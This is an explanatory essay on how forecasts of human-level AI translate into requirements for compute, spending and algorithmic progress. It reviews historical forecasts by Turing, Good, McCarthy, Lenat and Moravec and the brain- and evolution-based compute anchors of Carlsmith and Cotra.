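# Compute, funding and conceptual progress implied by forecasts of near-term human-level AI

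## What a date for human-level AI commits the forecaster to

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do it. No such system exists yet, and researchers, companies and forecasting groups have published arrival dates ranging from 2027 to beyond 2100. Anyone who predicts a date, such as 2030, must also expect that by then somebody will have enough computation to build human-level AI, and that investors or governments will have paid for it. They must also expect that engineers will have organised themselves to use that computation and will know good enough methods.

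Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda written at Oxford, gives a similar list of plausible key inputs to AI progress: computing power, talent, data, insight and money. Computing power and money are far easier to measure than insight, because chip sales and company accounts leave a record of them, while insight has no unit. Most quantitative forecasts therefore start from computing power. *Grokking bioanchors*, Epoch AI's guide to the best known of these forecasts, explains that if computing power is the main bottleneck, forecasters can use a measurable quantity to estimate when human-level AI will arrive.

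### The target

Forecasters use several terms for what they predict. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means something close to human-level AI, though definitions differ between forecasters. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world would rival that of the industrial revolution. Because the term is defined by effects, a system that automated scientific research and little else might qualify. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a much narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up.

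The choice of definition matters a great deal, even between two that sound alike. In a 2016 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, Luke Muehlhauser proposed that human-level AI must match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations that the US government lists, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition. The AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

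The cost limits alone differ by a factor of 2,000. For a job that pays $50 an hour, Muehlhauser's definition allows the machine to cost $500,000 an hour, and the institute's allows $250. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, estimates that the price of computation has fallen by an average of about 30% a year over the past decade. At that rate, a machine that only just met the first limit would take another 21 years to meet the second. If better methods and cheaper chips together cut the running cost tenfold a year, it would take a little over three years. Two forecasters who agree about every technical fact could therefore still give dates decades apart because they use different definitions.

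Muehlhauser also discussed other thresholds. Someone interested in the job market might choose the point when machines replace the median worker in 70% of occupations for what a human costs. Someone worried about losing control of AI might consider only a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and accept any cost. Whatever the list, the date depends on when machines reach human level at the hardest occupation on it. By then, they will probably be far better than people at many of the others.

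Survey respondents do not seem to make these distinctions consistently. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which academic AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Since an occupation consists of tasks, it is hard to see why the second should take 69 years longer than the first. The wording of the question evidently affected the answers more than any estimate of the inputs did.

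### Units of computation

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. A modern AI chip runs at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, so 10,000 of them running continuously for 100 days would perform a little under 10^26 FLOP. Forecasters count such large numbers in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10^26 is two orders of magnitude above 10^24. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce one model.

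Developers train current language models in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its errors. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Wiblin explains that this works especially well for coding because a computer can check whether the program runs. Both stages count towards training compute.

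Inference is the computation that a model uses each time someone gives it a task. A developer can often get better answers by letting a finished model work for longer, but the extra cost recurs with every task. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts this among four drivers of recent progress, along with pretraining, reinforcement learning and the software that lets a model act as an agent. Developers may still have a good deal of room to increase spending on inference. Wiblin reports an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, of software tasks that AI models completed at about 3% of the cost of human labour. On similar tasks, a company could spend about 30 times as much before the AI became as expensive as a person, and about 170 times as much before it reached the Forecasting Research Institute's limit. It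 is unclear how much better the work would be, since longer thinking brings diminishing returns.

The reason to expect anything from more training compute is a set of regularities called scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, which researchers fit to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's error to the resources used in training it. A common form is

L(C) = L₀ + k × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, L is the model's average error in predicting text, L₀ is a floor that no amount of computation will get below, and k and b are constants that researchers estimate from the data. The exponent b is small. If it were 0.05, ten times the computation would cut the removable part of the error by about 11%, and halving that part would take about a million times the computation. Progress of this kind is expensive but fairly predictable. The formula covers prediction error only,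 though, and a forecaster who wants a date for human-level AI has to add a second link, from low error to the ability to do a job. That link is much less certain.

Better methods reduce the training compute needed to reach any given level of ability. Suppose a developer needed 10^25 FLOP to reach some level last year and needs only 10^24 with this year's algorithms and data. The efficiency gain is ten, so a run of 10^25 FLOP with the new methods will do as well as a run of 10^26 FLOP would have done with the old ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. The gain is usually called algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data.

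### The basic relation

Training compute is itself the product of what a developer spends and what each dollar buys, so effective compute has three factors:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic gain

or, in symbols, E = S × P × A. Here S is the cost of the training run in dollars, P is price-performance in FLOP per dollar, and A is the gain from better algorithms and data since a chosen base year, in which A equals 1. With round numbers, $100 million at 10^18 FLOP per dollar buys 10^26 FLOP, and methods ten times as efficient as those of the base year raise this to an effective 10^27.

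Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, combined these factors in a way that most later models follow. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, then used forecasts of hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when that much computation would be attainable.

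Because the factors multiply, so do their growth rates. Suppose that spending on the largest training run triples every year and that better methods also give a factor of three. If the price of computation falls by 30% a year, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much each year. The product is about 13, slightly more than one order of magnitude a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* reports similar recent growth, about tenfold a year. Cheaper hardware contributes least in this example, and in a given year it may contribute nothing. Wiblin notes that the cost of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and the middle of 2026, as demand grew faster than supply.

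A forecaster can use the relation in either direction. To use it forwards, the forecaster estimates the effective compute that human-level AI requires, projects the three factors, and finds the year in which their product reaches that amount. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses this method for a related target, the automation of nearly all AI research and development. METR, which evaluates AI models, says the two main uncertainties in that forecast are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute translates into the share of real tasks that AI can do.

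If human-level AI requires R times the effective compute of today's largest training run, a forecast that it will arrive in n years implies that effective compute will grow by a factor of R^(1/n) each year. If R is 10,000, arrival in four years would require tenfold growth a year, which is in line with the recent trend. Arrival in two years would require hundredfold growth a year, and a forecaster who predicts this needs to explain where the additional factor of ten would come from.

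Many forecasters expect AI to supply this progress. The three factors are not independent, because AI systems that take over part of AI research may raise A faster than human researchers could. Several models account for this feedback. One of them, *GATE* (2025), also covers hardware research and the division of computation between training and inference. The feedback can make the forecast date much earlier, but the forecast then depends on how much research speeds up when AI does more of it.

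### Missing ideas

All of this assumes that some finite amount of effective compute would be enough. If human-level AI needs an idea that nobody has had, there may be no such amount for existing methods, and the year projected from spending and chip prices could pass without human-level AI. Most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken with by 2016 thought software would be the bottleneck. As an example, Muehlhauser noted that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, yet nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could survive outdoors like a bee.

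Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finds two limitations of today's models especially plausible: they do not keep learning from experience as people do, and they need far more data than people to learn the same thing. Wiblin adds that they may also lack original insight and the ability to cope with situations very unlike those in training.

Recent experience gives some reason to discount such lists of obstacles. Wiblin recounts that in late 2025 AI agents went from too unreliable for most uses to capable of substantial programming projects, with no visible progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. More computation and more reinforcement learning seem to have been enough. But programming is the most favourable case, because the feedback is so good. When an AI agent ran a café in Stockholm in 2026, it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them, and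 the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The loss is weak evidence that the agent managed badly, because most new cafés with human managers fail too.

### The range of dates in late 2026

The shortest forecasts leave very little time for any of the inputs to grow. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Since 2001, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has put the probability of human-level AGI by 2028 at 50%, as the AI Futures Project noted at the end of 2025. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, so around 2028 or 2029 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing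 whether one that knew only the science of 1911 could derive general relativity. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for "full automation" (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The medians that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in April and May 2026 for its 90th-percentile definition of AGI are later still, at 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which each group gave a median probability of 80%. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their even-odds date is in the late 2050s.

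Definitions account for part of this range, but Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about the inputs. In their conversation with Patel, Erdil said their main disagreement was over the feedback from AI to AI research. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that within three years AI will improve its own methods by many orders of magnitude on a roughly fixed stock of chips, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If Kokotajlo is right, A can supply most of the growth within a year or two. On Erdil's view, the date depends much more on how quickly companies can add computation and data.

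## Early forecasts that named the resources required, 1950 to 1990

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, estimated how much storage and labour a convincing machine would need, and weighed better methods against more labour. I. J. Good, John McCarthy and Douglas Lenat later made forecasts that also named the resources required, in dollars, person-years or numbers of geniuses. Enough time has passed to compare all four forecasts with what happened.

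### Turing's sixty programmers

Turing's target was narrower than human-level AI. In the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer with 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes.

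The storage figure came from the brain. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing favoured the low end, and supposed that most of the capacity held visual impressions, which a machine that communicates by text could do without. He also thought the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough, because their components worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. That left the programming. Turing wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, so he could work out how long it would take to fill the store:

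10^9 digits ÷ 1,000 digits a day = 10^6 days ≈ 3,000 person-years = 60 people × 50 years

The calculation holds only if everyone works about 333 days a year and, as Turing admitted, throws nothing away. He wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. The initial program would then be short, and teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

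Computers reached the size Turing predicted on time. A home computer in 2000 often had 128 megabytes of memory, just over 10^9 binary digits, but nobody had a program that could use it to pass the test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes five-minute games in which interrogators tried to tell a person from a model. When Meta's Llama 3.1 was instructed to adopt a persona, interrogators judged it to be the human 56% of the time. That model has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 binary digits each take up 6.5 × 10^12 binary digits, about 6,500 times the storage Turing predicted. A model built only for the imitation game could probably be much smaller.

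Meta's method turned out to be closer to Turing's alternative, since the training procedure rather than a team of programmers set nearly all of those digits. But the training was very different from a child's education, because it used about 15 trillion fragments of text, which would take a person more than a thousand lifetimes to read.

### Good's price for an artificial brain

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, estimated a date and a cost for an artificial brain in a lecture that IBM published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He guessed that a "really useful" one would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. This assumed that someone would succeed within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He expected that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could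 then design a better one, and that an "explosion" of progress would follow. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had just obtained a grant of $100,000, a thousandth of that cost, for work on the perceptron, an early artificial neural network.

Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) moved the date to 1978 and put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, as quoted by Muehlhauser, or about $500 million with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. Good said he set the cost so high because the human cerebral cortex has about 10^10 neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches. The central estimate therefore allows five cents per neuron. He added that the estimate might be too high, since future electronic parts would run about a million times as fast as a neuron. If one part could do the work of many neurons in turn, the machine would need far fewer parts.

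Three years later Good used a much higher unit price. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. Good calculated that simulating all the neurons of a brain at $10 each would cost $100 billion, which is 200 times the central estimate of 1962 and 20 times the top of its range, although the number of neurons was the same.

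US consumer prices have risen about elevenfold since these forecasts, so the figures convert roughly as follows.

| Good's forecast | Date of the machine | Cost at the time | Cost in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1972–1989 | $100 million | $1.1 billion |
| 1962 | 1978 | $500 million ($50 million to $5 billion) | $5.5 billion ($550 million to $55 billion) |
| 1965 | probably before 2001 | $100 billion, to simulate every neuron | $1.1 trillion |

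Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. That is more than Good's central 1962 estimate for the whole undertaking, and eight years of spending at that rate would exceed the top of the range. Adjusting for consumer prices understates how large Good's estimate seemed at the time. In 1962, $500 million was about 0.08% of the US economy, and the same share today would be roughly $25 billion.

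Good borrowed another writer's estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the world, and made the "keynes" a unit of value. He thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million keynes, but that its builders were unlikely to raise more than a thousandth of one, which was £100 million, or $280 million at the exchange rate of the day. Even this might be hard to obtain before the machine existed. He expected that by about 1980, close cooperation between people and computers would produce feats impressive enough to attract large grants.

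Good believed the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network that learned from positive and negative reinforcement. This design is more familiar now than it was for much of the intervening period. The machine would need to handle ordinary language easily, and most of its parts would have to work in parallel. He imagined connecting them by tiny radio transmitters, which turned out to be unnecessary.

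Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in a 1963 article quoted by Muehlhauser that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain. Good's price covered the parts but not the cost of learning how to connect them.

### McCarthy's Einsteins

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and founded Stanford's AI laboratory, said in a 1977 article that progress would require conceptual breakthroughs. He estimated that it would take 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and said "you want the Einsteins first". His estimate of the time needed was five to 500 years. The article is the earliest version of this forecast that Muehlhauser could find.

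In 1972, while arguing for continued government funding of the Stanford laboratory, McCarthy estimated that human-level AI was five to 500 years away. He thought that the main problems were not yet fully identified and that at least one major stroke of genius was necessary. After that, human-level intelligence might follow within a few years or might need many more discoveries.

Later versions differ in ways that change the meaning. A 1978 article applied the range of five to 500 years to domestic robots. By 1981 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was quoting McCarthy as saying four to 400 years. BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* dates the recipe to 1978 and adds two Maxwells and five Faradays, without giving a source. It also drops the instruction about order, so it presents genius and money as requirements of the same kind.

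The most important part of the forecast is its order, with conceptual discovery before large-scale engineering. The Manhattan Project could use a huge budget because physicists had discovered nuclear fission a few years before it began, and its managers knew what they were trying to make happen. A comparable AI programme in 1977 would have had to choose a design without knowing whether any available design could work. Money could still pay for more researchers, and so for more chances at a discovery, but McCarthy saw no way to schedule one. His range is wide because nearly all of it is time spent waiting for that discovery. If the discovery came at once, engineering might take five years.

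McCarthy's forecast range of 1982 to 2477 is so wide that it is hard to refute. Its geometric midpoint is 2027, 50 years after he made the forecast. That is close to the shortest forecasts made today, but he gave no sign of thinking that year especially likely.

A serious objection to the recipe is that it leaves out computers. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1977, had a peak speed of about 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP/s. At that speed it would have needed about two billion years to perform 10^25 FLOP, and developers now use more than that to train their largest models. An Einstein of 1977 who had invented today's methods could have tested them only on toy problems. Besides ideas, the field needed several decades of progress in chips, which manufacturers made mostly to serve customers outside AI.

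### Lenat's encyclopedia

Douglas Lenat thought that AI already had good enough ideas but lacked knowledge, which people could type in. In 1984 he began the Cyc project at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium that US companies had formed in response to Japan's programme to build intelligent computers. In *CYC* (1985), Lenat, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd set out a plan to encode the contents of a one-volume desk encyclopedia, together with the common sense that its writers expected readers to have. For example, a reader of "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened" knows without being told that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news.

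The labour estimate was as simple as Turing's. The encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long, and a trained worker could encode at least a paragraph a day. At 200 working days a year, the job would take 150 person-years, which is 15 years for 10 workers or three years for 50, the range the team intended to hire. This excluded the researchers' own work on the first 400 articles, which they expected to go much more slowly. They allowed about ten years for the whole plan.

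The forecast by Lenat and his colleagues depended on a sharp fall in the number of new common-sense entries needed for each encyclopedia article. In 1985 each new article required dozens, but they guessed that after a few thousand articles the number would settle at about 0.1. At that rate 30,000 articles would need 3,000 further entries, compared with 720,000 at two dozen each. They acknowledged that the rate might not fall, and said that failure to get close to encoding the encyclopedia within a decade would call for "serious replanning".

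In 1986 Lenat gave a larger estimate, that completing Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years. By 1995, when he published his second paper called *CYC*, staff had spent about 100 person-years and entered about a million statements by hand. These statements were meant to be enough for the system to continue learning by reading, starting in the mid-1990s. Lenat wrote that the project was moving towards that point and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years.

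The system never took over the job of adding to its own knowledge. Ten years later, MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) reported that Cycorp, which had taken on the project, had 54 employees besides Lenat and was selling services mainly to pay for the work. Customers did get some use from the system. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes one case in which Cyc flagged possible insider dealing after finding from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other. But for each new application, staff still had to interview experts and enter what they learned.

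Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc*, published in 2025, puts the eventual total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. The labour was 13 times the 1985 estimate and twice the 1986 estimate. The number of entries was 120 times the 1986 minimum, though many may have been simple facts rather than the general rules Lenat had in mind. Spending averaged only $5 million a year over forty years, very little by current standards. But a somewhat larger budget seems unlikely to have been enough, because the knowledge base grew about thirtyfold after 1995 without reaching the point at which it could learn for itself.

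Lenat argued against starting with machine learning because he thought a machine would need common sense before it could learn from text. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", a reader needs to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are, and Lenat argued that statistics about words could not settle such questions. By 2020, language models trained on text were answering about 90% of such questions correctly.

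### Which numbers held up

The cost forecasts held up best. Good's figures from 1959 and 1962, in today's money, are of the same order as what a leading developer spends in a year or less. His reasoning was wrong, though. He multiplied a count of neurons by an implied price per neuron, whereas developers today pay mostly for chips that run experiments, train models and serve customers. The brain also has 86 billion neurons, nearly nine times the number used in the $100 billion calculation. The amounts may be similar partly because Good was guessing at a very large project that somebody might conceivably fund, and AI companies spend about as much as investors will give them. Nobody has built human-level AI yet, so its full cost could still be far above his range.

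Turing correctly predicted how much storage would be available, which depended on steady improvement in electronics. As far as anyone has shown, he was wrong about how much storage the task needs. That depended on how compactly a program can hold what a person knows, and he had no example to measure.

A labour estimate is useful only for the method it assumes, though it can look right by coincidence. Cyc took 2,000 person-years, close to Turing's estimate of 3,000, and its staff spent them on much the same kind of hand-coding that Turing had in mind, but they did not produce a machine that could pass for an adult. OpenAI, with several thousand employees by 2025, puts in 3,000 person-years in about a year, but its staff do not write the model's knowledge line by line.

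The dates were the least accurate part of these forecasts. Turing was about 25 years early, even for the imitation game. Good's machine had not appeared by 1978, and by 1970 he had already moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. Part of the error was in the hardware forecast. Good was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, but commercial processors first did so in 2000. The larger error was to assume that the method would be ready when the hardware was. Few forecasters in the years that followed tried to estimate what human-level AI would require. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI from the period 1971 to 1992. Two are by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and all three rest on when computers would match the computing power of the brain.

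## Estimating the compute needed from brains and evolution

The human brain is the only known system that can do everything human-level AI is supposed to do, so some forecasters use it to estimate how much computation such AI would require. They first estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to match a brain. They then decide what a developer has to reproduce, which might be a brain at work, the learning of a whole childhood, or the evolution of brains from the first neurons. Finally, they convert that into training compute. The result is called an anchor, a known quantity that serves as a starting guess for an unknown one. The choice of what to reproduce matters most, because it can change the answer by 17 orders of magnitude even with the same estimate of the brain's speed.

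### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec took up the question as a student of John McCarthy in the early 1970s, when he found that the laboratory's computer was far too slow for even simple stereo vision. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and that only ideas were missing. Moravec estimated that the brain performs roughly 10^12 switching operations a second, a million times the speed of the computers AI researchers were using. In 1974 he suggested wiring together a million of Intel's new microprocessors, which he thought an Apollo-scale effort could do in ten years for a few billion dollars.

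For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec started from the retina, whose circuits neuroscientists understood unusually well. It detects edges and motion, and robot vision programs did much the same. An extract from his next book, Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the arithmetic. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting on one patch of the image. A program needs about 100 instructions to make one such report, and the retina processes about ten images a second:

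10^6 reports × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10^9 operations a second

Scaling this up by the number of neurons gave 10^13 operations a second for the whole brain. In 1998 he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, which raised the estimate to 10^14.

Moravec predicted in 1988 that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations a second before 2010 and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at more than 10^13 operations a second. A $700 graphics card passed the same speed in 2017.

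Human-level AI did not follow. How badly this counts against Moravec depends on which date one takes from his book. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imagined dialogue, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) has Moravec predict "strong AI" for around 2010, when the first sufficiently powerful supercomputer was due. But Moravec also wrote of "human equivalence in 40 years", meaning 2028, when he expected the hardware to be cheap.

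Either way, Moravec estimated only the computation needed to run a mind, and left out the computation needed to produce one. In machine learning, training a model takes vastly more computation than using it once. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and needed about 10^19 to train. At 10^13 operations a second, the Virginia Tech machine would have taken 32 years to perform as many operations as a brain does in its first 32 years, even if someone had known what program to give it. Moravec expected researchers to use increasing computer power to evolve the algorithms, but he did not estimate how much computation that would take.

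### The brain's speed

In 2020 Open Philanthropy published a far more thorough estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, whose training was in philosophy. For Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He gave most weight to counting the signals that pass between neurons. A neuron sends out electrical pulses called spikes, which reach other neurons through connections called synapses. According to his shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, there are 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and an average neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one spike at one synapse, the total is:

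(10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses a second) × (1 to 100 FLOP each) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of the 10^11 neurons, which again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s in total. He thought the compute needed for learning would probably fit within this range, partly because the processes involved are slower than ordinary signalling.

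Another method, like Moravec's, scales up from a part of the brain that software can imitate, and its results depend heavily on the software. Neural networks that predict the retina's output on natural images use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's estimate for the retina, and imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. An efficient image classifier working at a human pace needs only 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has 1–10% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s if the visual cortex only classified images, but it does much more.

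Landauer's principle sets a physical upper limit. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most roughly 10^22 erasures a second. The remaining method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts, a research group, used it to estimate about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith did not check the figure.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary. These figures estimate how much compute is enough, not the minimum. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out how many a new one needs. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

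Many earlier estimates lie between 10^12 and 10^17 FLOP/s, but most of them multiply the number of synapses by firing rates, so an error in that method would affect them all. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, also counted possible computations inside the neurons' branches and arrived at 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, a reply to Dettmers, treats how much compute brain-like algorithms need as an open question. Neuroscientists cannot yet settle it because they have no reliable way to measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs in a behaving animal.

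### A lifetime of learning

The simplest way to allow for training is to count the computation a brain performs while its owner grows up. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, took a billion seconds, or about 32 years, as the time from birth to peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Google exceeded this total in 2022 when it trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and developers now use more than ten lifetimes' worth of computation to train their largest models. None of those models is human-level AI, so a lifetime's computation was not enough with the methods available.

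Cotra had expected this, and *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) set the median for this anchor a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. One reason was that machines learn from much more data than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about 300 billion fragments of text, which would take a person some 3,000 years to read. Another was that evolution may have given babies useful expectations about faces, objects and language. Human products also tend to compare worse with nature's in what it takes to make them than in what it takes to run them. An informal comparison by Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, found that manufacturing typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy as growing the natural equivalent.

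Cotra then ruled out amounts of computation below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10^27 FLOP. AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft, had already used 10^23 FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. If that much computation, or somewhat more, could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have paid to train one. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 10^28 FLOP.

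Even the higher figure may now be achievable. If better methods have tripled the effectiveness of each FLOP every year since 2020, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods. That weakens the case for this anchor, although its distribution has a long upper tail.

### From a brain-sized network to a training run

Cotra put most weight on a different approach, in which the brain sets only the size of the model and experience with neural networks determines how much training a model of that size needs. The formula is:

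training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model uses per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much as a person would in one second. P is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the model. K × P^α is the number of training examples the model needs, and H is the length of each example in subjective seconds.

Cotra set F at 10^16, ten times the central estimate for the brain, because she thought the network designs of 2020 were somewhat less efficient than the brain's. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. At human speed, they would process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. With F at 10^16, this implies 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Cotra centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

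Cotra estimated K and α from evidence about how the need for data grows with model size. In a worked example, she used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. A model with 3 × 10^14 parameters then needs about 6.5 × 10^14 examples, or roughly two per parameter. If each example lasts a subjective year, the calculation is:

10^16 FLOP per second × 3.2 × 10^7 seconds × 6.5 × 10^14 examples ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP

This is close to Cotra's median of 10^38 for tasks of that length. But Cotra combined whole probability distributions, and her medians for shorter tasks are up to 20 times lower than the same multiplication would give.

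Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. H is how much experience a model must go through before the training procedure can evaluate its performance. A model predicting text can be evaluated immediately, while one running a company might need years of experience first. The compute requirement is proportional to H, so increasing H from half a minute to a year raises the requirement about a millionfold.

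The case for a large H begins with the claim that a transformative model must learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Standard training procedures are much less efficient, and decades of work had not changed that. A developer would therefore have to train a model to be a good learner, much as evolution selected for good learners. Each generation in evolution lasted months or years, and it may take that long to tell which of two learners is better.

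Developers could also shorten H in several ways. Human feedback could reward a model now for actions expected to help much later, as a teacher rewards homework today because it will help the student in ten years. Developers might train short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. For example, OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 learned to play strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about 20.

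Training will probably involve examples of many lengths, and the average length depends heavily on the mix. Cotra tried a simple model in which lengths range from one second to 32 years, each ten times the previous one. A fixed share of the training examples has the shortest length, the same share of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on. The average length is 15 minutes if the share is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%. In 2020, nobody had evidence to tell which of these cases was more realistic.

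### The genome, evolution and the full set

Training a brain-sized network may require finding more information than evolution had to. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, yet it specifies a brain with at least 10^14 synapses. Cotra's genome anchor keeps the brain-sized F and long training examples but sets the parameter count, P, at 7.5 × 10^8, or one parameter per byte. She doubted that researchers could soon design such a network, because each parameter would have to control millions of times as much computation as in existing networks. She also tested the idea on a smaller problem. By her formula, training a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain to learn a new video game in an hour would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million in 2020, which explained why nobody had done it. If a genome's worth of parameters were enough, the training would cost less than $3 million, and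 somebody would probably have done it already.

Evolution itself gives the highest anchor. The earliest neurons appeared around 600 million years ago, or very roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor over that period was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, with a nervous system worth 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

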